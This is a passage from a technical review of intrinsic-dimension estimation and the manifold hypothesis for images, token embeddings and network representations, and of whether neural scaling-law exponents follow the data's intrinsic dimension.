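For some image collections, the estimated dimension does plateau as the scale changes. Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 3.5, close to the expected 3, for 598 pictures of a face that vary in two pose angles and one lighting angle. For handwritten 2s from MNIST, they estimated 13.4 using subsets of 300 to 500 images. The full set of 1,032 gave a higher estimate, which they attributed to noise. For handwritten 1s, Doimo found no clear plateau, and the estimates rose from 8 to 13 as the scale became finer.

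Different classes in a dataset, such as handwritten 1s and 2s, may have different intrinsic dimensions. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) propose that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions, roughly one for each class. They estimated the dimension of each class separately with the Levina–Bickel estimator, which Pope and co-authors had used on whole image collections. The estimates varied widely between classes in five of six collections, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The ranges changed little with the number of neighbours, k, so the choice of k does not explain them.

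Their evidence that the manifolds are separate is indirect. A generative model that transforms random noise by a continuous function cannot produce a set with gaps, so if the data have gaps between classes, training one such model per class should work better than training a single model, even with the same total computation. On MNIST, a standard measure of the difference between real and generated images fell from 19.1 with a single model to 13.5 with one per class. It rose to 23.7 when the images were grouped at random instead of by class, so the improvement did not come from having several models. CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. On SVHN, random groups did better than the true classes, and on CIFAR-100, separate models did much worse, perhaps because each class has few images.

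Diffusion models can estimate the intrinsic dimension of large images, but the estimate depends almost entirely on scale. Yeats and colleagues applied both of their methods to pictures of cats generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5, which represents each picture by 16,384 numbers. The estimated dimension was most of 16,384 at low noise levels and approached zero at high ones. The dimension is in the thousands if the fine texture of fur counts as variation, but much smaller for a learner that needs only coarse features.

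### Inside neural networks

Many researchers have estimated the dimension of a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the input. For example, *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (Kang, Richards and Sabatini, 2026) reports TwoNN estimates for networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, with widths that varied by a factor of about a hundred. The estimate grew slowly with width and stayed far below the number of units. Studies of many networks also find that the estimate rises in early layers and falls in later ones.

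Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that this rise in the estimates cannot reflect a rise in the true dimension. Almost every layer in common use is Lipschitz, meaning that it increases distances by at most a fixed factor L. It therefore sends a ball of radius r into a ball of radius L·r, which must contain at least as much probability. As the radius shrinks, the probability in a ball cannot fall faster after the layer than before it, and since the dimension is the rate of this fall, it cannot increase. Yet the estimates rose in several image networks and in the language models Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia on 10,000 passages of text. Since the error changes from layer to layer, they conclude that even comparisons between layers are unreliable.

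A language model has a finite vocabulary, so texts of limited length have only finitely many possible representations, and a finite set has dimension zero.

Both arguments concern the limit of ever smaller distances, which no data set reaches. Suppose the inputs lie on a ribbon of width 0.01 and neighbours are 0.1 apart. An estimator gives a dimension of about 1. If a layer stretches the ribbon's width a hundredfold, the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension was already 2. At the scale of the data, the increase is correct, because the width is now detectable, and that scale also determines how fast a learner improves.

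Schulte and Rügamer's measurements of the language models fit this reading. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1 and raises the estimate. If r₁ and r₂ grow from 1 and 1.2 to 5 and 5.2, the dimension at which r₂/r₁ would be the median ratio rises from 4 to 18. The estimates also rose and fell with a measure of how evenly the variance spreads over linear directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect this spread rather than the dimension of a manifold.

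### Token embeddings and the manifold hypothesis

A language model starts by replacing each token (a word or part of a word) with a list of numbers called its embedding. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether these embeddings lie on a manifold. They note that the test by Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan can't be used here because the values of its key constants are unknown.

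In their own test, Robinson and colleagues count the tokens within a distance r of a given token and plot the logarithm of the count against ln r. On a manifold, the slope equals the dimension and stays constant for r below the reach, so a significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold. If the data instead fill a thickened manifold, such as a tube, the slope may fall as r increases, from the full dimension to that of the underlying manifold. Robinson and colleagues call this weaker hypothesis the fibre bundle hypothesis, and only an increase in slope is evidence against it.

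| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle (small r, large r) | Median dimension (small r, large r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 | 389, 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096, 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 | 48, 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 | 108, 5 |

The tokens that fail the test are mostly word beginnings and fragments. They make up only about 0.1 per cent of each vocabulary, which is also the share expected to fail by chance at a significance level of 0.001 if the p-values are not corrected for testing many tokens. Robinson and colleagues state that theirs are corrected. Even if they were not, multiplying the smallest p-value for each model by the number of tokens would still give about 0.01 or less. So each model very probably has some irregular tokens, but their number is less certain.

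The results are stronger evidence against the tokens lying on a manifold than against their lying near one. The median dimension is much lower at large distances than at small ones, as it would be for a noisy manifold, and the test rejects the fibre bundle hypothesis at few tokens. But the local dimension varies greatly within a model. In Mistral7B, it ranges from 9 to 220 across the middle half of the tokens at small distances, which a single manifold cannot explain unless most of the variation is estimation error.

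The test also depends on the reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by eye from a sample of the plots. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, a strongly curved manifold could still fit the data.

### Volume, curvature and reach

Nobody can check such a guess on real data, because the true reach is unknown. Koulakis and Seibold therefore built image collections whose geometry is known almost exactly. One consists of drawn shapes that vary in size, orientation and position along two axes, so d is 4, while D is 4,096. Another contains photographs of 20 objects that vary in viewing angle, size and rotation of the image, so d is 3. They generated images on a dense grid of these settings, used the differences between neighbouring images to find the tangent directions, and computed the manifold's volume, curvature and reach from those directions.

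They used this to follow the manifolds through an autoencoder. Curvature rose and reach fell in the deeper layers, which suggests the manifolds came closer to intersecting themselves. The manifolds of different classes moved apart towards the middle layer, where the representation is most compressed. A network can thus make classes easier to separate while making each class's manifold less regular.

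They also fitted flat patches to the drawn shapes and measured the largest distance from the true manifold to the fitted one. This distance fell roughly as n^(−1/d), more slowly than the n^(−2/(d+2)) that is possible with noise in the normal directions. For d = 4, the two rates are n^(−0.25) and n^(−0.33). Flat patches are not an optimal method, so the result is consistent with the minimax theorem, but it shows that a common method can converge more slowly than the best possible rate even on clean images. The approach works only up to four or five dimensions, and on very fine grids the pixels distort the curvature.

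### Which assumptions the data put in doubt

The assumption of a single dimension looks doubtful for both images and tokens. The theory does not require it, since Kpotufe's nearest-neighbour rule adapts to the dimension around each point, and the Minkowski dimension of a union is the highest dimension among its parts. But the part with the highest dimension can dominate the error. If half the inputs have dimension 4 and half have dimension 12, the rates for s = 1 give errors of 0.01 and 0.14 at a million examples, and the average of 0.07 comes almost entirely from the 12-dimensional half.

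The results of Hamm and Steinwart, Nakada and Imaizumi, and Nagler and Langer require only that few small balls cover the data, not that the reach is positive, so they still hold when there are sharp points or intersections. The theorems for noise of fixed size do need a positive reach, so irregular tokens and nearly intersecting manifolds affect them most.

Ratios of neighbour distances give little information about how evenly the data are sampled, because the density cancels out. If there are gaps between classes, the data cannot have a density that stays above a positive constant on one connected manifold, but each class could still have such a density on its own manifold. Bounds on the average error over sets of low Minkowski dimension do not require even sampling, but guarantees at every point require some form of it, because a learner cannot predict well where it has almost no examples.

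## Whether real learning curves follow the intrinsic dimension

A learning curve shows how a learner's error falls as the number of examples n grows. If the squared error is C·n^(−2s/(2s+d)), taking logarithms gives

log(error) = log C − (2s/(2s+d))·log n.

On log–log axes this is a straight line whose slope depends only on d/s, the ratio of the intrinsic dimension to the smoothness. The slope alone cannot test the formula, because nobody knows s for real data. For example, an exponent of 0.1 means that d/s is 18, which fits d = 18 with s = 1, d = 9 with s = 0.5, or d = 36 with s = 2. For any estimate of d, we can choose s to match any exponent between 0 and 1.

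In synthetic problems, the target's smoothness s can be known, and Wu and Maggioni's algorithm came fairly close to the predicted exponents. For real data s is usually unknown, so a test has to vary the intrinsic dimension d without changing the difficulty of the target, or use a prediction in which s cancels.

### Images of chosen dimension

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, controlled d with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture. If all but 16 of the numbers are set to zero, the pictures have an intrinsic dimension of at most 16, because the network cannot raise the dimension of its input. They generated 32-by-32-pixel pictures of two dog breeds with 16, 32, 64 or 128 nonzero numbers, then trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to tell the breeds apart using training sets of increasing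 size. ResNet-18 needed more training examples to reach a given error on 1,700 test pictures when more of the numbers were nonzero.

They then kept all 128 numbers free and resized the pictures to between 16 and 256 pixels a side, so D ranged from 768 to 196,608. This had little or no effect on the number of examples needed.

These results support the claim that learning depends on d rather than D, but they do not test the exponent, because Pope and colleagues did not fit one. The true dimensions are also uncertain. For 10,000 pictures of one breed, the Levina–Bickel estimate was 19 with 16 free numbers, 28 with 32, 32 with 64 and 31 with 128. Either the last 64 numbers hardly changed the pictures, or the sample was too small to show their effect. Freeing more numbers also makes each breed more varied, which may bring the two breeds closer together and make the boundary harder to learn for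 reasons other than dimension.

For real images, Pope and colleagues took five random pairs of classes from each of four collections. The estimated dimension rose from about 10 for MNIST through SVHN and CIFAR-10 to about 20 for ImageNet. The number of examples needed mostly rose in the same order, but some curves crossed at small sample sizes, and the curves for SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than their dimensions suggested. Pope and colleagues conclude that dimension is not the only property that matters. For example, the best accuracy at the time was 99.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 93.5 per cent on CIFAR-100, although CIFAR-100 had the slightly lower estimated dimension. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images of each.

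Pope and colleagues had more control with images of letters. They applied up to four kinds of transformation (scaling, shifting, rotating and shearing) to a fixed set of characters and fonts, which raised the estimated dimension from 1.8 to 6.1. The number of examples needed again mostly rose with the dimension.

They also added noise to each CIFAR-10 image by drawing a random point from a cube with sides of length 1 and between 256 and 2,560 dimensions, randomly oriented in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space. The network needed more examples when the cube had more dimensions. But because the side length was fixed, the typical length of the noise also grew, by a factor of about 3.2 from the smallest cube to the largest, so the noise may have made learning harder by obscuring the picture. Since the labels still belonged to the clean images, a learner that could ignore the noise might keep the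 original exponent and lose only a constant factor. Testing this would require comparing the slopes of the learning curves with the total noise held constant.

### Medical and natural images

In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) asked whether the same relation between dimension and error holds for different kinds of image. They trained six convolutional networks on seven collections of medical scans and four of natural images, with training sets of 500 to 1,750 images. Every task had two classes, such as scans with and without signs of cancer.

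Their prediction starts from the distance between a new input and the nearest of the n training examples, which is about n^(−1/d). If the network fits every training label, and neither its output nor the true label changes by more than K per unit of distance, the test loss is at most about K·n^(−1/d). The exponent differs from the regression rate because the labels are exact.

Within each group of datasets, the loss generally rose with the estimated dimension. But at similar dimensions and sample sizes, the networks tended to do much worse on medical scans, so dimension alone does not determine the error.

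Konz and Mazurowski attribute the difference to K, which they call label sharpness. They estimate it from the closest pair of images with different labels among 1,000 samples, with a closer pair giving a higher K. K was about 2.5 times as high for medical scans, where a small tumour can change the label of an otherwise similar image. In their formula, with 1,000 examples, that increase in K raises the loss as much as increasing d from 5 to 15.

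Label sharpness can explain why the medical losses were higher, but not why they rose more steeply with dimension on a logarithmic scale. In the formula, K multiplies the loss by the same factor at every dimension, so it raises the logarithmic curve without making it steeper. Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge that other differences between the two kinds of image may be responsible. Their range of sample sizes is also too narrow to test the exponent, since for d = 10, n^(−1/d) falls by only 12 per cent between 500 and 1,750 examples.

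### Sharma and Kaplan's scaling law

A scaling law is a power law that describes how a network's loss falls as the number of parameters N or training examples grows. Researchers first found such laws by experiment. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, then proposed that the intrinsic dimension d sets the exponent for N.

They assume unlimited data, so that only the network's size limits its accuracy. The rest is the earlier count of cells and weights with s = 2, since a ReLU network is piecewise linear. N parameters allow about N cells of width h = N^(−1/d), and the error in each is about h². The squared error is therefore about

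h⁴ = N^(−4/d).

Classifiers and language models usually minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability the model gives the correct answer. If the true probabilities are pᵢ and the model's are pᵢ + δᵢ, the cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by about Σ δᵢ²/(2pᵢ). The terms linear in δᵢ cancel because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The excess is again proportional to h⁴, so the exponent is still 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan treat this as a lower limit, since a network may learn a target with simple structure faster.

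To test this, they trained "student" networks of different sizes to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, using fresh examples at every step. For each teacher, they fitted the exponent α in N^(−α) and measured the dimension of the students' last hidden layer. The measured dimension was close to 4/α.

The match with the number of inputs was weaker, as that number rose by about 5.5, instead of 4, for each unit of 1/α. When Sharma and Kaplan picked the most nonlinear of 5,000 random teachers, this slope fell to 4.6, which suggests that ordinary random teachers are simpler than generic functions of their inputs. They also changed the loss to the p-th power of the error, for which the same calculation gives an exponent of 2p/d. The measured exponents followed this formula for a teacher of dimension about 7.

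Real data gave less clear results. On CIFAR-10, 4/α matched the measured dimension well for small convolutional networks, but on three simpler image collections the losses followed power laws less clearly. For GPT-type language models, α was about 0.076, so 4/α was about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90. These values are consistent with 4/d as a lower limit on α, but 4/d does not predict α itself. The tokens of a single passage had a dimension of only about 7, so Sharma and Kaplan suspected that one number may not describe language data at every scale.

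*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extended the theory to the number of examples, n. In its experiments, the exponent for n stayed the same when classes were merged into broader ones, which suggests that networks mainly learn the geometry of the inputs. But merging classes removes some boundaries and leaves others unchanged, so the exponent would also stay the same if the remaining boundaries were just as hard to learn.

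Sharma and Kaplan also expected the best networks to represent the data in the fewest dimensions. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Properties of Neural Multivariate Regression*, found a limit to this for networks that predict several numbers at once, such as the torques in a robot's joints. Networks predicted poorly when their last layer had a lower dimension than the targets, because the layer contained too little information to reproduce them. Above this threshold, reducing the dimension helped when the training data were few or noisy.

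### Predictions for language models

In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) proved the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for the best-fitting transformer when inputs lie exactly on a manifold, labels have no noise and s is at most 1. They then set s = 1 and compared the resulting exponent, 2/(2+d), with experiments.

They trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models. They varied the amount of data by three orders of magnitude and estimated d by applying the Levina–Bickel method to the last layer's representations of tokens. The measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions. TinyStories had the highest exponent and the lowest estimated dimension, as the theory predicts.

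The agreement depends on choices that the data do not determine. For web text, doubling the width of the model's representations raised the estimate of d from 15.6 to 18.7. This lowers the predicted exponent from 0.114 to 0.097, a change almost as large as the reported margin of error. If s = 2, as Sharma and Kaplan assumed, the predicted exponent for d = 15.6 would be 0.20.

One prediction avoids both s and d. In this theory the exponent for parameters is α_N = 2s/d and the exponent for examples is α_D = 2s/(2s+d), so

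α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N).

Havrilla and Liao applied this relation to published exponents for GPT-2 and for Chinchilla, a later language model. The table also includes predictions from the two estimates of d.

| Model and exponent | Basis of prediction | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, parameters | 4/d with d = 90 (lower limit) | 0.044 | 0.076 |
| GPT-2, parameters | 2/d with d = 15.6 | 0.13 | 0.076 |
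| GPT-2, examples | exponent for parameters | 0.070 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, examples | exponent for parameters | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The relation requires α_D to be smaller than α_N for any values of s and d. This is true for Chinchilla but not for GPT-2. Sharma and Kaplan had already noticed that α_D, the exponent for examples, is usually slightly larger than α_N, contrary to classical theory.

Part of the mismatch may come from how researchers fit the curves. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model has a positive loss, and the theory describes only the excess above that minimum. Havrilla and Liao fitted a line to the logarithm of the total loss. If two thirds of the loss is unavoidable, an exponent of 0.3 for the excess appears as a slope of 0.1. The Chinchilla fit subtracts an estimated minimum but the GPT-2 fit does not, which is one likely reason their exponents differ so much.

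### A prediction from word correlations

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) present a theory of how far back in a text a model can usefully look. They use it to predict the exponent for examples without s or d.

The strength of the correlation between tokens t positions apart falls roughly as t^(−β). Estimating this correlation from a text of n tokens gives a random error of about n^(−1/2). The model can therefore detect correlations only up to the distance at which t^(−β) = n^(−1/2), which is t = n^(1/(2β)). If β were 1, 100 times as much text would extend this distance tenfold.

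A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. Its remaining uncertainty, given the previous t tokens, approaches a minimum like t^(−γ). Inserting the greatest usable distance gives

excess loss ≈ n^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ as 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained two types of transformer on each and report that the learning curves closely matched the predicted exponents. The prediction depends partly on the networks, because they estimated γ from the losses of trained models, as counting long contexts directly would take far too much text. However, different architectures gave consistent values of γ.

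Unlike the manifold theory, this theory also predicts that the curves of loss against n for all context lengths t should coincide when n is divided by t^(2β) and the loss by t^(−γ). In the experiments, they approximately did.

Both theories fit the slope for TinyStories reasonably well, so that slope is not evidence for one over the other. A better test would use artificial texts whose correlations decay at different speeds but whose representations have the same estimated dimension. The exponent should then differ between texts under Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, but not under the manifold theory if s is also the same. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that a network quickly learns to use the context within its reach, an assumption they expect to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

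### Other sources of power laws

Kernel theories derive the exponent from a spectrum. They write the target as a sum of patterns, which a kernel method learns roughly in order of their strength in the data. If n examples are enough to learn roughly the first n patterns, and missing the i-th pattern adds i^(−1−a) to the squared error, the remaining error is about n^(−a). On a d-dimensional manifold, about k^d patterns have at most k cycles per unit length. For a target of smoothness s, the patterns beyond these contribute about k^(−2s) to the squared error. Setting n to k^d gives a = 2s/d, the exponent for exact labels.

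A manifold is therefore one possible cause of a power-law spectrum, and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* connects the manifold and spectrum accounts. But data that vary in every direction, by steadily smaller amounts, can also have such a spectrum. An experiment could separate the accounts by progressively shrinking some directions of the data, which changes the spectrum but not the number of directions. The experimenter would have to choose the scale for measuring d in advance, because measurements at coarse scales miss directions that have become thin. Cagnetta and colleagues also object that theories with a fixed kernel give little guidance for language models, which learn their own features.

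Another explanation is that a network learns many separate skills, some of which are needed much more often than others. Cagnetta and colleagues trace this idea to work by Michaud and co-authors in 2023. Suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−1−a). A network with room for N skills learns the most common ones, and the rest contribute a loss of about N^(−a). With n examples, only skills up to rank n^(1/(1+a)) appear often enough for the network to learn them, which leaves a loss of about n^(−a/(1+a)).

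These two exponents satisfy the same relation as those of the manifold theory, α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N), so the relation cannot distinguish the theories, and GPT-2's exponents are a problem for both. The loss on individual tasks would be more informative. If a network learns separate skills, its loss on each should drop fairly suddenly, and later for rarer skills. Under the manifold theory, the error should fall gradually everywhere. Researchers could also make rare skills more common in the training data. If this changes how steeply skill frequencies fall, it should change the exponent, whereas under the manifold theory, changing the density of inputs by a bounded factor changes only the constant.

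The structure of the target can also affect the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan added the outputs of three teachers, each with three inputs of its own. The inputs had nine dimensions in total, but the measured value of 4/α was about 3, as for a single teacher. The exponent therefore depended on the hardest component, as in Nagler and Langer's theory of compositions, and not on the total dimension of the inputs. Networks may learn language faster for a similar reason, since sentences consist of nested phrases. One could test whether a network exploits such structure by keeping the inputs and replacing the target with a generic one of the same smoothness. If it does, its error should fall more slowly on the generic target.

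A power law in the loss does not require one in the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Barkeshli and co-authors, who found power-law scaling for models trained on random walks on graphs, which have no explicit power-law structure.

### The slowdown from thin noise

If the target is generic, thin off-manifold noise should make a learning curve bend from the slope for d to the slope for D. Sharma and Kaplan mentioned this possibility but did not test it. They compared the data to a pancake so thin that only very large networks could resolve its thickness. Their experiments on where scaling ends used a fixed loss threshold to represent the unpredictability of real data.

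A straight learning curve is only weak evidence against such a bend, because even a long curve covers a narrow range of scales. A learner's neighbourhoods are about n^(−1/(2s+d)) wide. With s = 1 and d = 15, a thousand times as much data shrinks them by a factor of only 1.5. Similarly, if d is 53, multiplying a network's parameters by 100,000 narrows its cells by a factor of only 1.24. The bend is visible only if the thickness of the data lies within the range of scales the curve covers.

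With thousands of coordinates, a learning curve that bends because of noise in the inputs can also seem to have reached the minimum error set by unpredictable labels, because its slope after the bend is very close to zero. Reducing the input noise would separate the two cases, since it would lower the error at which the curve flattens only if input noise caused the flattening. A curve without a bend would not show that the inputs are free of noise, because a suitable learner need not slow down at all if the target depends only on the nearest point on the manifold.

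One could test this directly with Sharma and Kaplan's teacher networks, by letting four of a teacher's 20 inputs vary over a range of about 1 and confining the other 16 to a region of radius 0.1, with the output depending on all 20. The loss should then fall like N^(−1) until the network has about 10^4 cells, and like N^(−0.2) beyond that. With half the radius, the exponent should change at 16 times as many cells.
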